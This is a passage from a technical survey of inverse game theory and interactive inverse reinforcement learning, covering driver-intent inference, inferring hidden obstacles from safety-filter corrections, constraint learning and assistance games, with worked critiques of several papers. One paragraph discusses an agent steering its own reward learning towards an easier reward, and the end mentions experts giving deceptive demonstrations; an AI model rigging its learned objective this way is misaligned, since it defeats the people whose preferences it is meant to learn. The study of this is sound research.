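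Once the second car began to change lanes, the level-2 observer quickly identified the second driver's mistaken belief about the first driver. Its estimate of the first driver's belief moved in the right direction but never reached the true value, because the cars had separated and the belief no longer affected how they drove. Both observers eventually inferred the right target lanes. In this run, the level-2 observer's advantage was that it could explain the deadlock afterwards, but a robot trying to resolve a deadlock would need that explanation earlier.

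### Computing time and local equilibria

LUCIDGames has three unknowns for each other driver, and the filter needs two guesses per unknown plus one in the middle. Le Cleac'h and colleagues solved the resulting games in parallel on a 16-core processor and timed 50 runs of a merge for each number of cars:

| Cars | Guesses per update | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7.6 ms | 16.7 ms |
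| 3 | 13 | 26.3 ms | 37.7 ms |
| 4 | 19 | 87.3 ms | 94.0 ms |

Average update times are short enough for driving, but the standard deviations are large, so some updates take far longer. With four cars, an update one standard deviation above the average takes 181 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that the planner could run more often than the estimator. Jain and colleagues avoid the delay by solving the games for inference during training, but their system is then limited to the kind of encounter it was trained on.

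Local equilibria would remain a problem even with a faster computer. The merge has another equilibrium, in which the robot drops back and the other car goes first, and a solver usually finds whichever one is closer to its starting guess. If the other driver expects to go first and doesn't slow down, a robot whose solver has found the equilibrium where the robot goes first will infer $\theta=0$, meaning that the driver doesn't care about the gap at all. As in the Stag Hunt, the players' objectives don't determine which equilibrium they will play. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) mentions a separate line of research that takes the objectives as given and infers the equilibrium from the players' movements. A merging robot would need to infer both the other driver's objective and the equilibrium.

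### Choosing the cost features

Like D-ICRL, these methods depend on features that their designers choose. Peters and colleagues use five features: distance from the goal, closeness to other cars, speed, turning and acceleration. In Jain and colleagues' intersection, the goal position is the only unknown and the designers fix all the other weights, so the system can account for a hesitant driver only by inferring a different goal. (The same equilibrium conditions can also reveal a hidden constraint, such as an obstacle that only one player knows about.)

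*Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park et al., 2024) adds each player's discount factor to the unknowns. If a robot's model assumes that a short-sighted driver has more foresight, the robot may swerve unnecessarily when the driver brakes late for an intersection. Estimating the discount factors reduced trajectory error by an average of 33 percent.

Sun and colleagues use a neural network for the part of the cost that describes interaction between players, so they don't have to choose features for it. They train the network in under 20 minutes on fewer than 100 demonstrations. But it learns one cost for everybody before the encounter begins. During the encounter, the system updates its predictions of where each person is heading, but not its estimate of how much that person minds being crowded. LUCIDGames tries to learn this about each driver.

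Most of the tests described here also use simulated players who solve the same kind of game that the observer fits. Armstrong and colleagues include recordings of real people walking, cycling and driving. For these recordings, the only possible check is how well the model matches the people's movements.

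## Inferring a hidden obstacle from a teammate's corrected action

One action can be enough to reveal a constraint if the observer knows what the other agent would have done without it, whereas an observer may need many seconds of driving to estimate what a driver wants. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two robots carrying a piece of furniture to a goal. Only one robot knows about an obstacle on the way, and they can't send each other messages, so the other must infer the obstacle's location from a change in how the first one moves.

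### The safety filter

Each robot plans an action and then passes it through a *safety filter*, which changes the action as little as safety allows. For a round obstacle with centre $\theta$ and radius $r$, the filter uses the *barrier function*

$$h(s,\theta)=\lVert s-\theta\rVert^2-r^2,$$

which is positive when the robot's position $s$ is outside the obstacle and negative when it is inside. If the planned action is $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter outputs

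$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(s',\theta)\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s,\theta),$$

where $s'$ is the robot's position after action $u$. Here $\gamma$ is the *decay rate*, not the discount factor. It limits how much of the remaining barrier value the robot may use up in one step. If $\gamma$ were 1, the filter would only require the next position to be outside the obstacle, so it wouldn't intervene until the last step before a collision.

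Suppose the robot is at position 0 on a line, the obstacle has its centre at 3 and a radius of 1, and the decay rate is 0.5. The barrier value is $3^2-1=8$, so it must be at least 4 after the step. This requires $(s'-3)^2\ge5$, so the robot can go no further than $3-\sqrt5\approx0.764$. If it planned to move to 1.5, the filter stops it at 0.764.

### Running the filter backwards

The teammate knows the plan and sees the result, but doesn't know $\theta$. At the filter's solution, the correction satisfies

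$$u_{\text{safe}}-u_{\text{nom}}=2\lambda B^\top(s'-\theta),$$

where the matrix $B$ describes how the action changes the next position. The multiplier $\lambda$ is zero unless the barrier condition is *active*, meaning that it holds with exact equality. This equation is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard optimality conditions for a problem with constraints. It means that the filter pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle's centre, because that is the cheapest way to raise the barrier value. After undoing the effect of $B$, the teammate has a unit vector $\hat d$ that points from the centre to the robot's new position. The centre is therefore at $\theta=s'-t\hat d$ for some distance $t>0$.

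The distance comes from the active barrier condition. Substituting for $\theta$ and writing $e=s-s'$ gives

$$\gamma t^2-2(1-\gamma)(e\cdot\hat d)\,t-(1-\gamma)\lVert e\rVert^2-\gamma r^2=0.$$

The first coefficient is positive and the constant term is negative, so the equation has exactly one positive root.

In the example, the correction points backwards, so $\hat d=-1$ and $e=-0.764$. The equation becomes $0.5t^2-0.764t-0.792=0$, which gives $t=2.236$. This puts the obstacle's centre at $0.764+2.236=3$, which is correct.

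The formula doesn't include the size of the correction. Whether the robot planned to move to 1 or to 1.5, the filter stops it at 0.764 and the teammate infers the same centre. The teammate uses the plan to tell that there was a correction and which way it pointed.

### What the observer must already know

The teammate needs to know the planned action, the filter's decay rate and the obstacle's shape and size. If the robot had actually planned to stop at 0.764, a teammate who thought it had planned to go further would infer an obstacle at 3 that doesn't exist. In two dimensions, a wrong assumption about the plan can also change the inferred direction from the robot to the obstacle. In this example, an error of 10 degrees would move the obstacle's inferred centre by about 0.4.

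Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm computes planned actions for the whole team from everyone's positions, so a robot that knows its teammate's costs can work out the teammate's plan. Inverse-game methods try to infer these costs. A teammate with a different private goal could appear to be avoiding an obstacle when it was only heading toward that goal.

Mistakes about the filter or the obstacle have these effects in the example:

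| What the observer assumes | Inferred centre | Inferred near edge |
|---|---|---|
| The correct values | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Radius 2 instead of 1 | 3.80 | 1.80 |
| Radius 0.5 instead of 1 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| Decay rate 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 5.88 | 4.88 |
| Decay rate 0.8 instead of 0.5 | 2.04 | 1.04 |

A wrong radius does limited harm, because the errors in the centre and the radius partly cancel at the obstacle's near edge. A wrong decay rate is more serious. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.25 expects the filter to intervene from much further away, and so concludes that the space up to 4.88 is free, when the real obstacle extends from 2 to 4.

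### When one correction is enough

Nguyen and colleagues give three conditions under which a single correction determines $k$ unknown parameters, at least locally:

1. The constraint is active, so $\lambda>0$.
2. The matrix $B$ has rank at least $k$, meaning that the robot can move in enough independent directions.
3. The matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2_{s\theta}h$ has rank at least $k$, meaning that a change in any of the parameters changes the direction or strength of the barrier's push.

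If only the centre of a round obstacle is unknown, the third condition always holds and the answer is unique. A robot on a rail in a two-dimensional room fails the second condition because it can be corrected only along the rail.

An unknown radius fails the third condition, since $r$ doesn't affect the gradient of $h$ with respect to position. All three pairs of centre and radius in the table that use the correct decay rate stop the robot at 0.764. A second correction could distinguish them. If the robot tries to continue, the true obstacle stops it at 1.27, while the larger and smaller alternatives would stop it at 1.23 and 1.29. The observer would need accurate measurements to detect such small differences.

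The first condition depends on what the robot plans to do. If it plans to move only to 0.7, the filter does not change the plan. The teammate can rule out obstacles that would have changed this plan, but learns nothing else about where the real one is.

*Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization Based Controllers (Extended Version)* (2020) and *Feasible Region-based Identification Using Duality (Extended Version)* (2020) had already analysed similar controllers through their optimality conditions. In both, the observed robot avoids several other robots, and the active constraints show which of these restrict its motion.

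### When the furniture also limits the movement

The robots also have to stay close to a fixed distance $d$ from each other, within a tolerance $\epsilon$. If this *formation constraint* is active at the same time as the obstacle constraint, the correction is the sum of two pushes:

$$u_{\text{safe}}-u_{\text{nom}}=2\lambda B^\top(s'-\theta)+2\nu B^\top f.$$

Here $f$ points along the line between the robots, and $\nu\ge0$ is the formation constraint's multiplier. In two dimensions, the correction gives two equations and the barrier condition gives a third, but there are four unknowns, namely the two coordinates of $\theta$ and the two multipliers. Many obstacle positions are therefore consistent with the same correction.

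Nguyen and colleagues choose among them by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert F(x)\rVert^2+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert x-x_0\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ contains the four unknowns and $F(x)$ the errors in the three equations. The starting guess $x_0$ comes from the earlier formula, which ignores the formation constraint. They solve the problem with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation, and prove that it converges if $\mu$ is large enough.

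The theorem only shows convergence to a stationary point of the penalised problem, although the paper presents this as convergence to the true constraint. A starting guess with $\nu=0$ and the matching value of $\lambda$ already satisfies all three equations exactly, so Newton's method leaves it unchanged and attributes the whole correction to the obstacle. For instance, if the obstacle pushes the robot back by 1 and the furniture pulls it sideways by 0.5, the inferred direction is wrong by 27 degrees. Two corrections made at different positions would give six equations for six unknowns, which should usually be enough to separate the two effects.

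In one test with both constraints active, Nguyen and colleagues tried many starting guesses around the learning robot, and Newton's method found the true obstacle from most of them. That can't happen in every arrangement, because other obstacle positions also solve the equations. It could happen if the obstacle were in line with the two robots, because the furniture's pull then wouldn't change the direction of the correction.

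To avoid inferring obstacles that don't exist, the algorithm ignores corrections that are smaller than a noise threshold or that the formation constraint alone can explain. It also checks whether the inferred obstacle matches one of the robot's known obstacles.

### Taking turns

To apply its formation constraint, a robot must predict where its partner will be next, which is impossible if both are reacting to obstacles that the other doesn't know about. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have one *demonstrating* robot at each time step and make the others *learning* robots. The demonstrator avoids every obstacle it knows, and the learners avoid only those that the whole team knows. After each step, the learners check whether the filter changed the demonstrator's plan, and if so they infer an obstacle and add it to their list. The role then passes to the next robot, and every robot knows whose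 turn it is.

To keep the learners safe in the meantime, the demonstrator stays further from the obstacle than its own safety requires, using an enlarged radius of $r+d+\epsilon$ in its filter. If the obstacle has radius $r=1$ and the robots stay $d=2$ apart with a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.2$, the demonstrator keeps at least 3.2 from the obstacle's centre. Its partner is never more than 2.2 from the demonstrator, so the partner stays at least 1 from the centre even if it has learned nothing.

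This protects the partner only while the demonstrator knows about the obstacle. The safety proof assumes that the learners know all of a robot's obstacles once it has had a turn as demonstrator, but they learn nothing from a turn without a correction. Suppose the team is a single point and the radius of 1 in the line example is the enlarged radius. With a decay rate of 0.8, the robot that knows about the obstacle can move from 0 to 1.39 without a correction. If the other robot then demonstrates and the team moves the same distance again, the team ends up at 2.78, which is 0.22 from the centre. With a decay rate of 0.5, two uncorrected moves can take the team no further than 1.53, still outside the enlarged radius, and the filter would correct a third move of the same length. A low decay rate therefore helps the learners because corrections happen earlier.

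### Simulations and two quadrupeds

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which two robots moved through a two-dimensional space with two or three randomly placed obstacles. They compared their inference method with *input matching*, which searches for an obstacle position that would make the filter output the observed action. They limited this search to 100 iterations so it could run in real time. They also tried a simpler filter that only requires the next position to be outside the obstacle, which is equivalent to a decay rate of 1.

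| Filter and inference method | Collisions | False obstacles | Position error | Obstacles discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, inverted filter | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Barrier, input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Simple, inverted filter | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Simple, input matching | 6.7 | 0.0 | – | 0% |

The choice of filter affected safety more than the choice of inference method. With the simple filter, the demonstrator often didn't react until the learner had hit the obstacle. The tiny position errors mostly confirm that the algebra is right, since the observer knew the exact filter and radius. The 10 percent of obstacles that the best method missed may include some that the team never came near.

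The method also worked in demonstrations with teams of three and four robots. In another demonstration, two teams crossed paths without colliding. Each team treated the other as a moving obstacle and increased the safety radius by the furthest the other could travel in one time step.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested two Unitree Go2 quadruped robots joined by a rope. The rear robot knew about the obstacles, and the front one had to infer them. In one test the robots went around a circular object, and in the other they passed through a gap between two walls, whose ends the filter represented as circles. The front robot inferred the obstacles in time in both tests, and the pair reached their goals. Nguyen and colleagues reported no success rates, so these two demonstrations show that the method can run on real robots but not how often it works.

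Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots' positions, and each robot had direct access to the other's filtered action. Because the action in this model is an acceleration, the robots didn't have to estimate accelerations from noisy positions.

### Constraints from recorded games

An observer can invert the safety filter from a single step because the filter looks only one step ahead. An agent that plans its whole path may begin to avoid something long before reaching it, so an observer needs to consider the whole path. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, infer constraints from complete recordings of several agents. They assume, as Peters and colleagues do, that the agents played a local Nash equilibrium. The observer knows the costs and the form of the constraints, but not the constraint parameters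 $\theta$.

Leaving out the terms for the dynamics and any known constraints, agent $i$'s path must satisfy

$$\nabla J_i+\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\theta)=0,\qquad g_i(\theta)\le0,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,\qquad\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta)=0,$$

where $J_i$ is the agent's cost and $g_i$ is the unknown constraint. In most of their tests, the cost is the sum of the squared distances between successive positions, which favours a straight path at constant speed. A bend in the path then provides the same kind of evidence as a correction by the safety filter. If one robot bends its path to stay exactly 2 metres from another, its minimum distance is 2 metres. (*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) states the same conditions for a single demonstrator.)

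The last condition means that, at every moment, either the constraint is active or its multiplier is zero. Zhang and colleagues represent this choice with binary variables, which turns many such problems into mixed-integer linear programs that standard software can solve. Inferring round avoidance zones took 0.03 seconds for two agents and 6.24 seconds for 100. Box-shaped zones took longer to infer, at 5.37 seconds for ten agents.

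When several parameter values fit the recordings, the method keeps them all. A new path is guaranteed safe if it is safe under every remaining value, and guaranteed unsafe if it is unsafe under every one. Many paths may fall into neither group. These guarantees depend on the assumed costs and equilibrium being correct.

An inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, so it drops out of the first equation and does not affect the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one agent must stay at least 1 metre from a second agent, and the second must stay at least 2 metres from the first. They never come closer than 2 metres, so the first agent's constraint is never active. No number of recordings of these two agents would show whether its minimum distance is 1 metre or 1.5 metres. A planner that allows for every possibility would keep the first agent nearly 2 metres from all other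 agents, including those it could safely approach. The experiments mostly avoid this problem because the researchers chose demonstrations in which the unknown constraint was active.

They also compared their method with an earlier one by Peters and colleagues that represents collision avoidance as a cost. Over 100 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, the cost-based plans violated the true constraint 36 percent of the time, while plans based on the inferred constraint never did. The cost was a logarithmic penalty that becomes infinite only when the distance between the agents reaches zero, so no weight on it can completely rule out distances below 2 metres. The result is good evidence against using that penalty for a hard limit, but a better-chosen cost might have performed better.

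### Learning from better paths that the expert avoided

The optimality conditions only compare a path with slight variations of it. A constraint that is inactive along the path may still have ruled out a better path further away. Likelihood-based methods such as Scobee and Sastry's learn from the absence of such paths.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use this kind of evidence in a method for a single agent called CF-KKT. The observer knows the reward but not the dynamics or the form of the constraint. The method works as follows:

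1. It trains a model of the dynamics on the expert's recorded steps.
2. It takes stretches of 24 steps, randomly changes the expert's actions, and uses the model to simulate what would have happened.
3. It keeps the simulated paths that would have earned more than the expert's actions, including an estimate of later rewards.
4. It trains a neural network to mark these paths as forbidden, while the optimality conditions and the expert's own path help to set the boundary.

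An optimal expert would have taken any better path that was allowed, so every path kept in the third step should break the constraint somewhere. In five simulated robot tasks, 92 to 100 percent of the kept paths contained a real violation.

The researchers also tested the two sources of evidence separately. They measured how many steps each learned constraint would allow in a set of 200,000, some of which broke the true constraint:

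| Task | True constraint | Optimality conditions only | Better paths only | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| BlockedAnt | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| BlockedHopper | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

Optimality conditions alone usually allowed too much, because they say little about places the expert never went. Better paths alone led the network to forbid everything. Combining them was closer to the truth on average, though still too strict in all five tasks. (These percentages don't show whether the learned constraint allows the *right* steps.)

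In four simulated mazes, CF-KKT's learned forbidden areas had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main rival method. In the robot tasks, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints committed 35 to 97 percent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's, but they still broke the true constraint in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps. ICSDICE also received data that might contain violations. CF-KKT learned its constraints without that data, but Zhang and colleagues then used it to train the policies for this comparison.

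CF-KKT depends on the expert being nearly optimal. If a clumsy expert misses a better path that is allowed, the method will wrongly treat the miss as evidence of a constraint.

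## Learning another agent's reward while interacting with it

A robot helps a person through a maze by opening doors, but it doesn't know where the person wants to go. Every door it opens changes the person's route, so the robot's choices affect the data it learns from. Most learners described so far only watched, apart from a few such as the merging robot in LUCIDGames.

### A human who teaches

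*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human and a robot who share one reward function $r(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)$. Only the human knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values. Sharing the reward means that if a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee for itself.

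Because both players earn the same reward, the human can gain by teaching the robot. In one example, they make paperclips worth $\theta$ each and staples worth $1-\theta$ each. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta=0.49$. In isolation, the human's best action is to make two staples, worth 1.02, but the robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.02 from their own action but gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever the combined value of 51 exceeds the value of either 92 staples or 92 paperclips, which holds for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554.

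A standard learner assumes that the human's action is the best one in isolation, so if the human makes one of each supply, it would infer that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The robot still makes the right supplies, but its estimate of $\theta$ can be off by as much as 0.054.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with several areas of high and low reward. An expert who simply maximises reward goes to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. A teaching demonstration visits other good areas too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot learned more from teaching than from expert demonstrations on all three measures.

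A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot always does worse if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching than if it wrongly assumes the person isn't. This is a reason, when in doubt, to use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes the person isn't teaching.

To act optimally, the robot only needs to track the current state and its belief about $\theta$. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the belief update depends on the human's whole policy, since the same action means different things when the human is teaching and when they are just doing the task. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an exponentially faster way to solve these games, which also allows for human mistakes. *AssistanceZero*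 (2025) uses a Minecraft-like environment with about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$. These solutions still need the human and the robot to settle on compatible strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead gives algorithms that let each player learn its own strategy over repeated rounds.

### The learner designs the maze

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) also assumes a shared reward, but the robot commits to a policy at the start of each episode and the human then plans a response. From the human's point of view, the robot's policy is part of the environment, so the robot in effect creates a new environment for the human in each episode.

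They prove that if the robot could choose any transition probabilities, it would have a policy that makes the human's optimal response reveal the whole reward function, up to scale and an added constant. For example, suppose there are prizes A, B and C in three rooms. If every door is open, the human's choice shows only which prize they like best. But the robot could offer a choice between B for certain and a door that leads to C with probability $p$ and to A otherwise. If the human prefers C to B and B to A, and switches from B to the uncertain door at $p=1/2$ as $p$ increases, then B's value is halfway between those of A and C.

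The robot can't pick the ideal policy in advance, because that policy depends on the unknown reward. But it can use the theorem to check a guess about the reward in a single episode, by playing the policy that would be ideal if the guess were right and seeing whether the human responds as predicted.

Their algorithm for an optimal human is simpler. After each episode, the human's response gives a set of linear inequalities that the true reward must satisfy. The robot picks a random reward that satisfies all the inequalities so far and plays the best policy for it. The average loss goes to zero if any guess bad enough to cause a loss can lead to a response that contradicts it.

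In one experiment, a human moved a cart around a seven-by-seven grid to collect three prizes, while the robot unlocked two of the four doors around the cart at each step. Within a few episodes, the robot was losing much less reward than a learner that had seen only the human's response to the first policy. In a harder version, the simulated human made mistakes and the robot saw only one trajectory per episode. More trajectories from the same maze improved the estimate of the human's reward, but trajectories from new mazes improved it much more.

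A learner that influences its own data has to account for that influence. If the robot locks a room and the person stops going there, a learner that ignored the lock would infer that the person didn't want to go in. An agent that is trying to maximise the reward it is learning could even benefit from such a mistake, because some rewards are easier to satisfy than others. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards an easier reward, and *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The inequalities of Kleine Büning and colleagues take the robot's policy into account, so staying out of a locked room doesn't count as evidence that the person didn't want to go in.

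A learner can also choose the expert's environment without acting in it. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or weight of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in each available environment. Their learner then repeatedly chooses the environment where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward the learner knows least about.

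For linear rewards, they prove that the loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly as $1/n$ over $n$ rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. The main guarantee assumes that the learner knows how prone the expert is to mistakes, and a wrong assumption adds an error that more data doesn't remove.

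### Two agents with different rewards

A car and a pedestrian at a crossing share the goal of avoiding a collision, but each also has the goal of crossing quickly, so their rewards are neither identical nor opposite. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BISIRL, an algorithm for two agents whose rewards may have any relationship. One agent, the learner, can observe its own reward $r_l$ but not the reward of the other agent, the expert.

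BISIRL has a parameter vector $\theta_e$ for the expert's reward and another, $\theta_l$, for the learner's. The second seems unnecessary, since the learner can already see what it earns. But Mao and colleagues want the two learned policies to be a solution of some Markov game, so the learner doesn't adjust its policy directly. It adjusts $\theta_l$ and computes both policies from the game with rewards $r_{\theta_l}$ and $r_{\theta_e}$. The problem is

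$$\min_{\theta_l}\;-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\theta_l,\theta_e^*(\theta_l)}}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_l(s_h,a_h)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_e^*(\theta_l)=\arg\min_{\theta_e}L(\theta_l,\theta_e),$$

where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions plus a small penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta_e\rVert^2$. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner plays its part of the current joint policy against the real expert and records a batch of complete trajectories.
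2. At the lower level, it improves its estimate of the expert's reward by taking a few gradient steps on $\theta_e$. The gradient is expected minus observed features, plus the effect of the penalty.
3. At the upper level, it estimates how changing $\theta_l$ would affect its own true reward, then takes one step on $\theta_l$.

BISIRL therefore learns between batches rather than during a trajectory. If a pedestrian hesitates halfway across the street, the car's estimate of the pedestrian's reward doesn't change until the batch is complete.

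### Estimating the gradient with random changes

If $f$ is the upper-level objective, its gradient with respect to $\theta_l$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}f-\nabla^2_{\theta_l\theta_e}L\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta_e}L\big]^{-1}\nabla_{\theta_e}f.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing $\theta_l$. The second is the indirect effect, through the revised estimate of the expert's reward.

BISIRL estimates derivatives using *simultaneous perturbation*, which moves all the parameters at once, each by its own random amount, and then moves them all the opposite way. Each move requires a new joint policy, which takes a whole run of multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the estimate takes two runs however many parameters there are. Moving each parameter slightly up and then slightly down on its own would take 200 runs for 100 parameters.

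Suppose the function is $3x+y$, whose gradient is $(3,1)$. If $x$ and $y$ both go up by the same amount, the function rises by 4 per unit, so the estimate is $(4,4)$. If $x$ goes up and $y$ goes down by that amount, the function rises by 2 per unit, so the estimate is $(2,-2)$. The average of the two estimates is the true gradient, so the errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

The same method causes trouble for the second derivatives. For $x^2+y^2$, the true matrix and the estimates from those two perturbations are

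$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average is again right, but neither estimate is invertible, and the gradient formula uses the inverse. This happens whenever $\theta_e$ has more than one parameter, because every row of the estimated matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Mao and colleagues write that a suitable perturbation makes the estimated matrix positive definite, but a single perturbation can't do this. Averaging enough estimates would solve the problem but would require more policies.

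### New behaviour, old recordings

The formula also treats the recorded batch as fixed. It predicts how the estimate of the expert's reward would change with $\theta_l$ by refitting that reward to the old recordings. But if the car drove differently, the pedestrian would respond differently and the recordings would change too. The gradient therefore leaves out the learner's influence on its own data, which is what makes the problem interactive.

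This omission can make the gradient almost useless. In the paper's appendix, the joint policy is the soft Bellman policy for the *sum* $r_{\theta_l}+r_{\theta_e}$, as if one controller moved both agents. Suppose that both rewards are linear in the same features. If $\theta_l$ rises, the learner can fit the old recordings almost equally well by lowering $\theta_e$ by nearly the same amount. The predicted joint policy then hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero even if the learner is playing badly. With a single parameter, $\lambda=0.01$ and a second derivative of 1 for the likelihood term, the gradient is only 1 percent of the direct effect. (This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from its formulas.)

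Summing the two rewards also models conflict poorly. If the expert's reward is the negative of the learner's, the two cancel and the policy is completely random. In the experiments, Mao and colleagues instead compute the policies by multi-agent reinforcement learning with two separate rewards. This avoids the cancellation, but the derivation of the gradients no longer applies.

### When the likelihood loss is convex

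Mao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient after $K$ rounds is at most of order $1/\sqrt K$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. The proof requires the lower-level problem to be strongly convex, which gives it a single solution that gradient steps approach quickly. They justify this by stating that the negative log-likelihood is convex and the penalty makes it strongly convex.

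*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the negative log-likelihood is a convex function of the reward if transitions are deterministic, but may not be if they are random. In one example where convexity can fail, an agent can either go to place $y$ for certain or toss a coin that sends it to $x$ or $y$. Wherever it ends up, it can take a prize or leave it. In the only recording, the agent tosses the coin, lands at $y$ and takes the prize.

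| Value of the prize at $x$ | Value of the prize at $y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.48 |

The middle row is exactly halfway between the other two, but its loss is higher than both. That can't happen with a convex function.

The failure comes from too little data. With many recordings, the coin lands on each side about equally often, and the loss approaches a different loss that is convex in the reward for any transitions. The gradient of this second loss is exactly the expected features minus the observed features, which is what BISIRL uses. So for linear rewards, the premise can hold even when transitions are random.

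With a neural network, the second derivative of the loss has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the reward function. This term can be negative, and a small $\lambda$ may not outweigh it. The theorem assumes only that the rewards are smooth, so it covers many networks for which the premise may be false. The convexity results also concern a single reward-maximising controller, so they apply to the summed reward in the appendix but not to an equilibrium between two agents with separate rewards.

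### Four environments

Mao and colleagues tested BISIRL in four simulated environments:

- In a deception game, two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to keep an adversary away from it. The pair is the learner and the adversary is the expert.
- In a StarCraft II battle, the learner and the expert are allies fighting a stronger enemy.
- In a navigation task, a robot and a human cross paths on the way to their goals, and the robot should give way.
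- In a security game, an attacker tries to spread through a network of eight machines while the learner blocks one connection at a time.

All four baselines received information or assumptions that BISIRL doesn't use. The first knew both true rewards, and the second had demonstrations generated from both true rewards. The third, based on the method of Kleine Büning and colleagues, assumed that the learner and the expert share a reward. The fourth had demonstrations in which the expert followed its true reward and the learner followed its initial guess. These demonstrations never changed, so they contained no response to the learner's later behaviour. The table gives the learner's average total reward:

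| | Known rewards | Demonstrations of both | BISIRL | Shared reward assumed | Fixed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| StarCraft II | 19.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 17.6 |
| Navigation | −20.2 | −20.6 | −21.1 | −54.2 | −101.5 |
| Security | −17.0 | −17.1 | −17.4 | −21.7 | −20.1 |

In every environment, BISIRL came within 5 percent of the score achieved with a known reward. Assuming a shared reward worked just as well in StarCraft II, where the allies do share one, but much worse in navigation. The collision rate in navigation rose before it fell. At first the agents moved almost at random and rarely met, then they learned to head for their goals and got in each other's way, and finally they learned to avoid each other.

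In the deception game, two baselines scored higher than the one that knew the true rewards. This could happen because Mao and colleagues computed *both* sides' policies from the learned rewards, let them play each other and scored them with the true rewards. The learner's score includes the adversary's distance from the target, so it goes up if the modelled adversary plays badly. With fixed demonstrations, the learner scored 13.1 and the adversary scored −22.2, whereas the adversary scored −18.9 when the rewards were known. The learner's high score is therefore a sign that the method had the wrong model of its opponent.

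With the shared-reward assumption, the adversary's score also went up, to −13.1. The game isn't zero-sum, so players who cooperate can both do better than at an equilibrium. But a real adversary has no reason to cooperate, so this model is wrong too. BISIRL's scores of 4.8 and −19.5 are better evidence of a good model because both are close to the scores with known rewards.

Because of this scoring, the navigation result also doesn't show how the robot would do with the original simulated human. Mao and colleagues report the learned pair's performance, but not the reward the learner gets against the true expert, and they don't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

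### Experts who know they are being studied

BISIRL assumes the expert simply pursues its own reward. An expert who knows the learner will adapt may do better by pretending to want something else. Deceptive demonstrations can mislead an outside observer, but here they also change how the learner treats the expert.

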